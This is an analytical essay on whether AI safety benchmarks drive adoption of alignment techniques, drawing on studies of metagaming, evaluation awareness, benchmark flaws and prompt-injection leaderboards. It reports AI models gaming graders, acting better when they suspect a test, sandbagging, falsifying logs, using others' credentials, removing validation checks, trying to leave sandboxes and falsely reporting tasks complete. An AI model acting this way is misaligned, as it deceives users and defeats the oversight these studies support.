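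Some models also reason explicitly about how a tester will score them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) calls this metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. It includes any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario's story, whether or not that reasoning is correct. In one scenario, the model's reasoning included a guess that the scoring might look for certain keywords. Metagaming became more common while OpenAI was training its o3 model on capabilities, before any training for safety or alignment. It also rose in a scenario where the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

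### Goodhart's law in a simple model

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Let a model's safety score be

S = T + G

where T is its true safety and G is the effect of gaming. Both are measured from the average model, so they are centred on zero. Assume too that they are normally distributed and independent. Someone who sees only the score should then expect a true safety of

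E[T | S] = S × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(G))

For normal variables, the best prediction of T from S is a straight line with slope Cov(T, S)/Var(S). Because T and G are independent, the covariance is Var(T) and the variance of the score is Var(T) + Var(G).

Suppose a model scores 10 points above average. If gaming and true safety have equal variance across models, we should expect 5 of those points to reflect true safety. If the variance of gaming is four times as large, we should expect 2. The same fractions apply to the gap between two models. The last column below gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is also the safer one. This chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between S and T.

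| Variance of gaming, relative to true safety | Real share of an observed gap | Chance that the higher scorer is safer |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 85% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| Four times | 20% | 65% |

Even a heavily gamed leaderboard therefore ranks models better than chance, but it greatly exaggerates the differences between them. This exaggeration matters more for adoption than the table's last column suggests, because developers need to know the size of an improvement to decide whether a technique is worth its cost.

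Gaming a safety test can change how models rank only if some developers gain more from it than others. If every developer gained 10 points by the same trick, the ranking would stay the same, although all the models would look safer. Making the score a target does more damage when some developers game it much more than others.

Assuming that G and T are independent probably makes the test look more informative than it is. A developer that puts its effort into the test may have less left for safety, which would make G and T negatively correlated. If gaming has four times the variance of true safety and the correlation is −0.5, the slope falls to zero and a higher score predicts no extra safety. Assuming a normal distribution may also flatter the test. If gaming occasionally produces a very large gain, the highest scores, which buyers look at first, are the least trustworthy.

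### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already measurable in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a study that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. At telling the two apart, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models answered "test" too often, so a model that says it is being tested may just be showing that bias.

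A model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded the result, so this roughly thirtyfold drop is a weaker argument for adopting the technique than it would ordinarily be.

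The metagaming research includes an even larger improvement with the same problem. In one test, an agent records values beyond a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. Between a late stage of o3's capability training and its release, the rate of bad actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI said it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had learned to stop mentioning the grader. Researchers can't safely fix this by penalising reasoning about the grader, because a model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.

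Alignment training did not reduce metagaming in every test. In a test that told o3 a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent over the same period, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Judging the training by the log test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about o3's behaviour in this test.

In a small experiment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment covered only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they are what we would expect from a model that has learned to behave better when watched.

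### Worse behaviour in the test than in use

In the best direct comparison between a safety test and real use, all six models studied behaved less safely in the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how the models responded to warnings or restrictions during long tasks in a test and in similar real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models respected warnings less often in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

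The models often recognised the test. According to Infobae, their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. OpenAI had earlier confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of internal Codex conversations, far below the range for real cases. But OpenAI sampled general traffic, while Hsu and Arnesen chose moments when something had obstructed the agent, which may be when a model is most likely to suspect a test.

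A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.1 per cent overall. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's planted instruction has good reason to ignore it.

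Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its performance rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one. Knowing the objective may also explain Fable 5.2's response to the added line, which identified the test as a benchmark and described what it measured, though the models and tasks also differed.

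If we treat behaviour in production as true safety, the gaming term G was negative for all six models. An equal shift for all of them would not change their ranking, and OpenAI says that models with better test scores did tend to do better in production. But the largest gap between test and production exceeded the smallest by 27.2 points, so a model could in principle score 20 points worse than another on the test and still be safer in use. The researchers add that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

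*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary, describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to misbehave in such cases by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A safety test that looked like a test would therefore overstate the danger in ordinary conversation, but it might be about right for programming, where real work often comes with automatic checks.

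Safety tests seem to make models look better than they are in some cases and worse in others. Testers could correct for these errors if they always went in the same direction. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's concern that models might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities, which would make them look less dangerous than they are. Anthropic also says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives at best a rough estimate of how often it recognises one.

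### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

OpenAI combines three approaches because each has gaps. The first is static tests, which use fixed sets of tasks and criteria. The static tests for its GPT-6.2 models check, among other things, whether agents bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Static tests make it easy to compare models and notice when a known problem returns. But developers usually build them around failures they have already seen, and OpenAI acknowledges that this makes them less informative about the full range of real use. They also become too easy, and newer models may recognise a scenario as artificial when earlier ones did not.

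Monitoring a model in training and real use covers a wider range of work than a safety test does. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training, and can change or pause a run in response. It also monitors its agents at work inside the company. The results depend on what people ask for and what the monitors can detect, so a new model may look safer than the old one because its users gave it easier jobs. Safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next. And OpenAI's own researchers don't use agents the way a hospital or a bank would.

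OpenAI compares models on the same real work by having them continue conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. An agent may call tools that the original agent never used, so a separate language model simulates the tools' replies using a snapshot of the code and a record of earlier calls. Inconsistent replies can reveal the simulation, which brings back the problem of evaluation awareness.

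Adversarial auditing uses AI agents to search for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The auditors have considerable computing power and can change the task in response to what the model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't easily estimate how often the failure would happen in ordinary use, because the auditor keeps changing the conditions until something goes wrong. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the auditor may not have been capable enough to find its failures.

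OpenAI turns some audit findings into new static tests, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies. This is a sensible way for one company to offset the weaknesses of each method. It does less to encourage adoption across the industry, because outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's monitoring on its private conversations, and few could afford its audits. Static tests are the easiest for a rival to reproduce, but they are also the most vulnerable to gaming.

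### Capability benchmarks are flawed too

Doubts about safety scores are a weaker reason for pessimism if capability scores are just as bad, and some are. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark.

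OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI retracted the recommendation.

Rankings based on human votes have had different problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

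Coding agents and training techniques kept improving and spreading while these benchmarks were in wide use, so developers evidently managed with numbers that were only fairly hard to game. Premise 2 is that alignment has no number that is both trusted and hard to game, but adoption may not require one that good. Perhaps developers could manage with equally imperfect safety scores.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that the flawed benchmarks caused the techniques to spread. Muon, for example, spread largely because other developers confirmed that it trained models with less compute, which they could check by measuring loss and compute used. Companies that buy coding agents can try them on their own code. When one capability benchmark is unreliable, developers can use other evidence.

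The flaws also differ in how much they distort a comparison. A faulty test that rejects correct programs lowers every model's score and may barely change the ranking. Contamination and private testing help some models more than others, so they act like G in the simple model. Auditors could identify the faulty tests because a programmer can read a rejected solution and see that it works. Auditing an honesty test is harder because a lie can look just like a mistake.

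### Failures that users don't notice

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that users correct a misleading capability score but not a misleading safety score. If one coding model completes 70 per cent of a user's tasks and another completes 50 per cent, the user can expect 14 successes from the first and 10 from the second in 20 tasks, and may well notice the difference within weeks. But if a model does something catastrophic once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and most users would never see it either.

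Some failures are common enough to matter but easy to miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, found that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of 8,600 real sessions. At that rate, someone who runs 50 sessions should expect this to happen about once. One agent, asked to convert a set of software tests, deleted one it couldn't convert and reported the job complete with a green tick. The user would have to inspect the changes to discover this, and many people use an agent to avoid that work.

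The reply works less well as a general distinction between capability and safety. Over-refusal is a safety problem that users notice immediately, and a security hole in a program is a failure of coding skill that they may not notice for years. People other than the user can also look for failures. Zhang found the false reports by analysing session records, and a developer with access to such records could do the same. It therefore seems possible to develop a usable measure of misreported success in programming, even if few customers complain.

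Ruling out very rare failures takes many test runs. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it did in the test.

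## Do developers and buyers act on safety benchmark results?

Leading developers publish far fewer scores for safety than for capability. For the 2026 edition of its yearly AI Index, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) checked which of nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks developers had reported for seven well-known models. Responsible AI here covers fairness and factual accuracy as well as refusal and security. The table gives the counts from Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026).

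| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and 5 of 63 responsible AI results. In the table, xAI reported none of the nine capability results for Grok 4.1, and Meta and Mistral reported three each, although Stanford HAI concludes that almost all leading developers report capability scores.

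The counts understate the gap for buyers who want to compare models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have eight of the nine capability scores, so any two of them share at least seven. GPT-5.2's only responsible AI score is for StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks that no other developer on the list reported. The only other responsible AI results are three for Claude Opus 4.5 and one for Mistral 3 Large, so at most one of the 21 possible pairs of models has a responsible AI test in common.

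A developer may have tested a model even where the cell is empty. The nine responsible AI benchmarks include BBQ, from 2021, and several from 2024, so a developer that used newer tests or its own would get no credit. Two of the nine measure capabilities, hacking skill in Cybench and hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model. It complains that developers rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

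Most developers kept publishing capability scores even as the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. General secrecy therefore can't explain the gap. Measurement problems explain some of it. As Stanford HAI points out, a fairness metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. But tests of refusal and jailbreak resistance apply more widely, and developers report those inconsistently too.

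Röttger and colleagues counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues, who cite this count, complained that no mechanism ensured that major models were tested for safety. For HELM Safety, they ran every test on every model themselves, so developers could not omit results. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had published results for five models but did not name them, so the results could not help anyone choose between models.

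### How practitioners use benchmarks

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy.

The researchers behaved much as premise 1 would predict. They treated a better score as success, and one said that papers don't get published unless they beat the benchmark. People in product and policy jobs also used scores to compare models, but they wanted to know whether the better model was good enough to use. A hospital can see that a score of 80 is better than a score of 70, but it can't tell from the scores whether 80 is safe. One engineer compared benchmarks to body weight, which is a good way to track one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

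A bad score also had more influence than a good one. Interviewees described teams that looked for a mistake, or returned to an earlier version, after a score fell. Teams did not release a model because of a good score alone. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. That may overstate the case for the interviewees as a group. Hardy and colleagues tagged 10 interview passages as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and 2 as describing a result with no influence. Those passages include research decisions, where scores have the most influence.

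If companies treat safety scores in the same way, a benchmark will do more to help preserve existing fixes than to encourage new ones. A developer will look for the cause if its model's refusal rate suddenly drops, but it has less reason to act if the rate is merely lower than a rival's, particularly if its customers haven't complained.

Interviewees who worked on safety found public benchmarks especially unsuitable. One built tests for product features and couldn't use public benchmarks because his company's policy defined what counted as safe. A researcher on medical models said multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to performance in a clinic. A policy researcher thought it was possible to tell which of two models was riskier, but much harder to tell how risky either was in absolute terms, since nobody can fully anticipate how people will use a model.

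The builder of the feature tests also avoided giving colleagues one overall score, because improving one measure often made another worse. He said this "drives a lot of the developers nuts", since they wanted a single number to improve. His reluctance was reasonable, because a ranking can change a lot depending on how the measures are weighted, but having a single score was one of the things that helped ordinary techniques spread.

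Hardy and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory of information technology adoption, which predicts that people take up a tool when they expect it to do its job, find it easy to use, see others using it and have the infrastructure to support it. Benchmarks did well on the last three, but product and policy workers doubted that the scores gave them the information they needed. On this account, putting a safety benchmark on a well-designed website will do little to increase its use unless the score predicts something a buyer cares about.

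The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts, referrals and social media, and 16 of the 19 were men. Interviewees may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. The interviews took place in September 2024, before most companies had to consider AI agents, and covered benchmarks of every kind, not just safety benchmarks. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons practitioners give for ignoring scores, but not of how common each reason is.

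### Benchmark authors who don't know who uses their tests

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, for about an hour each, between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

The authors hoped that developers would use their benchmarks to improve models and that outsiders would use them to hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether either was happening. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference. "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used," he said. Even authors who had tried out their benchmarks with real clients didn't know.

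The interviewees in industry didn't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They used red-teaming, records of user activity, and user feedback, and they updated these tests as products and users changed. Published benchmarks mostly stay unchanged. Only one of the five authors regularly updated his, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected developers to train on any prompt he made public. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

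Neglect of this kind can sustain itself. An author who hears nothing from users has little reason to maintain a benchmark. The benchmark becomes outdated, practitioners trust it less, and the author hears even less. One interviewee said he dropped his plans to improve his benchmark because of the lack of feedback. A speed contest avoids this problem because every new record shows the organiser that people are still taking part.

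Some distrust would remain even with careful maintenance, since people disagree about what is harmful. The mental health benchmark's author found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, and he held several training sessions and rounds of labelling to get consistent answers. Another author thought that such disagreement was often genuine, because stereotypes that matter in one part of the world may not exist in another. If she is right, a company in India has good reason to be wary of a test labelled by American raters, even if those raters agreed with one another.

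Li and colleagues conducted only five interviews and recruited participants mainly through their own network and social media. Their invitation gave misinformation and hate speech as examples of unsafe behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence of how developers treat tests for cheating or deception by agents, which they may take more seriously because these failures interfere with paid work.

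### Distrust and indifference

A developer may omit safety benchmark results because it doesn't care about safety or because it doesn't trust the public tests. A better benchmark could persuade the developer to adopt it only in the second case.

The interviews point mostly to distrust of public benchmarks, since people who rejected them were often spending time and money on other tests. Some large developers also invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI says it has worked with external partners on testing since it launched GPT-4, including on biosecurity, cybersecurity and scheming. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI's tests included ones for jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming. A company would have little reason to let a competitor look for faults in its models if it thought safety testing was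 only for show.

Companies that use AI also seem to be paying more attention to responsible AI. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of businesses without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025. Gaps in knowledge were cited as an obstacle by 59 per cent of respondents, and budgets by 48 per cent. However, the survey had no respondents in China, and a company can have a policy without consulting a benchmark.

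A company that runs its own tests can publish the flattering results and withhold the rest. An outsider who sees a blank cell in a results table can't tell whether the test was unsuitable or the result was embarrassing. One author whom Li and colleagues interviewed suspected that companies often build and promote safety benchmarks as public relations. There would be stronger evidence that developers aren't indifferent to safety results if a company acted against its commercial interests after a bad one. OpenAI did so when it paused access to its long-task model, although the model's failures in use prompted the pause, not a benchmark score.

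Even sincere internal testing does little to spread a technique to other companies, because they can't rerun a private test on private logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have seen each other's results on the same tests, but that exchange was a pilot, and it compared finished models rather than individual techniques.

### Outside graders

Outside organisations have tried to supply scores that developers don't control. MLCommons, a consortium that sets standard tests for the industry, runs AILuminate, which grades the safety of chatbots. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI. When testers added jailbreak attempts, the safety performance of every model they tested fell.

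Product teams kept asking whether a model is good enough. MLCommons offers an answer by grading models in words, but it has to decide where "Good" begins, and a company that runs a children's service might draw the line elsewhere. The jailbreak results also mean that the grade depends on the assumed user. "Very Good" may be fair for a model that serves a firm's own accountants but may mislead if the same model is used on a public website.

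The AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to collect independent safety results in one place. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each on a single model. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks.

The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It gets many of its attacks from public contests, where people compete for prizes by breaking models without knowing which one they are attacking. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8 per cent) succeeded. About one entrant in four broke a model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

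The contests let Gray Swan refresh its attacks, which the authors Li and colleagues interviewed mostly failed to do. But because the benchmark is private, nobody outside the company can rerun it, check the grading or try a new defence against the same items. Safety testers have to choose between letting rivals reproduce a test and preventing them from training on it.

### Prompt injection and the race to the top

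The tracker's prompt-injection results vary even more than its cheating results. They give the share of cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions took control of an agent within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports rates of 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7 per cent, according to Fakti.bg, and the rate for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent.

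If every attack succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

If attacks were independent, a success rate of 94.3 per cent over 15 attempts would mean that about 17 per cent of single attacks succeed, and a rate of 2.3 per cent would mean about 0.16 per cent. The published rates differ by a factor of about 40, and the implied single-attack rates by a factor of more than 100. Real attacks aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so these conversions are rough. But they show that the number of attempts affects how far apart two models appear, and a buyer whose agents read thousands of outside emails would want to know the rate for many more than 15 attempts.

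Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told reporters that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. He had in mind companies that download an open-weight model and run it themselves. These companies have a practical reason to read the tracker, because they lack the developer's filters and depend much more on how the model behaves by default. But open-weight models generally did worse on it than closed ones, and companies often choose them for price or control, so a bad score may lead them to add their own filter and keep the model.

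Gray Swan's business is a reason for caution. According to iAfrica, the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and it has an independence policy. But it also earns money from the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers evaluations "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and its *Research-First AI Security* advertises testing and live protection to leading AI developers and to businesses that use their models. A company in this position could be tempted to go easy on a customer. It could also gain from exaggerating the dangers it sells protection against.

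The published results don't suggest simple favouritism. Nvidia partnered on most of the benchmarks, but its model came last both on prompt injection and in the November contest. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a subtler bias, such as choosing to test the attacks that Gray Swan's products stop best, because the test items are private.

### Who has acted on the results

Developers have taken part in at least some of this testing. In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of a prompt-injection contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. The attackers tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and no model resisted every attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The research paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 31 authors, 17 of whom worked for Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic.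 These companies probably considered the project worthwhile, but helping to design a test is a smaller commitment than changing a model because of the result.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, also reports results on an outside benchmark, a prompt-injection test from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as on an internal test with 129 browser environments. VentureBeat compared this card with the safety documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta to help corporate security teams choose between models. The results often couldn't be compared because the companies used different tests. OpenAI, for instance, reported an internal evaluation of its connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Some buyers evidently want these results, but in mid-2026 they couldn't compare them across companies without an outside tester.

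Governments have so far acted mainly as researchers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, worked on the contest paper with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers. Li and colleagues cite a draft NIST guide from 2026 on running automated benchmarks, and hope a body like NIST will collect information on who uses which test. None of this requires a developer to reach a particular score. When the AI Index and McKinsey asked businesses what influenced their responsible AI practices, 60 per cent named the EU's data protection law, 36 per cent an international standard for managing AI and 33 per cent NIST's risk framework. These mostly govern how a company handles data and risk, and a company can follow them without comparing models on a safety benchmark.

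There is much less evidence that anyone has bought, rejected or delayed a model because of a public safety score. iAfrica and Fakti.bg reported the tracker's launch, but neither named a customer that had changed its choice or a developer that had changed its plans. This is unsurprising because the tracker had just opened, and the safety indexes from Artificial Analysis and Arena are equally new. Yet HELM Safety had offered a full set of comparable results since 2024, and still only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two of the nine responsible AI scores in the 2026 AI Index. Developers may have felt no need to report tests that others were already running, but customers can't have been pressing them hard to do so.

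### Ranking models without crediting techniques

If buyers began to act on these scores, a developer near the bottom of the tracker would want to know what the leaders had done. But the tracker ranks finished products, so the developer would rarely learn this from the ranking.

Readers learn little from a ranking even when all the scores are public, as the results of Kaiyom and colleagues show. They gave nine models the HarmBench requests twice, once as written and once with a string of nonsense text added. An automated attack had found that this string could defeat refusals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The table covers two models from each of three companies.

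| Model | As written | With attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.483 |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o did almost equally well on the plain requests, but the attack cut the smaller model's score by about 10 per cent and the larger one's by about 25 per cent. OpenAI released both within about two months of each other, so the difference probably came from how it built them, but a competitor couldn't tell from the table what OpenAI had done differently. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the smaller model held up better in the OpenAI and Meta pairs and worse in the Anthropic pair. Changes to the training data, a new training method or a filter could each produce the same numbers.

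Other leaderboards have the same limitation. Knight and colleagues found a gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on FORTRESS, but Anthropic and Google made too many different choices for anyone to attribute the gap to a single one. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, also ranks whole models on its security leaderboard, which it announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

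To credit a technique, a tester has to run the same model with and without it. Gray Swan took a small step towards this on 2 December 2026, when it updated the tracker with prompt-injection results for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with Cygnet, a Gray Swan product. Comparing that entry with the plain model isolates a single change, which a developer needs to do before deciding whether the change is worth copying. Gray Swan also has the most to gain from a good result in this comparison, and because the test items are private, a rival can't easily check the result or enter a competing defence.

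A ranking can still encourage developers to improve. Google's results show every other company that a hijacking rate of about 2 per cent within 15 attacks is attainable, and a company losing customers over a rate of 65 per cent may put more people on the problem. Kolter's race could happen this way without any technique passing from one developer to another. It would be slower than copying, since each company would have to work out its own defence or learn the leader's from a paper or a new employee.

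## What made developers adopt the alignment fixes that have spread?

Developers have adopted several alignment fixes and safeguards, but a trusted score was only sometimes the main reason. A new measurement, customer demand, a public failure and a company policy often appear within weeks of one another, so a fix adopted after a new measurement may have had another cause. The order of events rules out some explanations, and it also helps to look for developers that had the measurement but not the other pressures.

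### Training on human preferences

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue text, so a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests. OpenAI fixed much of this in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained on human preferences.

The method had three steps. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that predicted the rankings. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

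σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. A gap of 1 point means a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers A, and a gap of 2 points means 88 per cent. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

OpenAI measured InstructGPT by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the new model's answer. Its contractors preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had been testing the models with customers for more than a year, and it made them the default in its paid service in January 2022, several weeks before it published the InstructGPT paper. ChatGPT, which it launched that November,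 used much the same training.

It is hard to say whether the win rate or customer demand led developers to adopt the fix, because the two were nearly the same thing. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the win rate in effect measured whether customers would like the product. The fix also took little computation, with the final training of the largest InstructGPT using less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3 had needed.

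InstructGPT behaved better than GPT-3 in some ways that customers might not have noticed. It gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often, and when it had to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a user asked for it. The contractors who rated its answers during training had put helpfulness to the user first. Raters' preferences therefore spread a fix for unhelpfulness very effectively, along with some improvement in honesty.

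Rivals followed fairly quickly. Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback for Llama 2-Chat, released in July 2023, about 18 months after OpenAI had made the technique the default. Adoption took six years if counted from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the idea by training simulated robots with human comparisons. The longer figure is probably fairer for a new alignment technique, since it includes the time it took to find out that the technique worked on language models.

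The next step in the method's history makes it easier to separate the score from other causes. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in May 2023, learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning step looks for the model π that earns the most reward after the penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. If β sets the size of the penalty, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

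π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The term with Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a person compares two answers to the same prompt. The language model can therefore act as its own reward model, and a developer can train it directly to reduce

−ln σ(β [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))])

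for each pair in which a person preferred A to B. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A while halving that of B, the loss falls to 0.626.

When GPT-4 judged a summarising task, it preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written reference about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for the older method. The lead was small, and later researchers found that the older method could win with careful tuning. Yet Hugging Face used DPO for a popular open model within five months, and Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. Developers more likely chose DPO because it was convenient. The older method keeps several models in memory and generates new text throughout training, and small mistakes in the settings can ruin a run, whereas DPO runs much like ordinary training. DPO spread partly because it was the easiest tool to use, as Seurat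 did among biologists.

DPO has since become a standard method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to fix misbehaviour in small models. For power-seeking, 95 per cent of the methods they proposed used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

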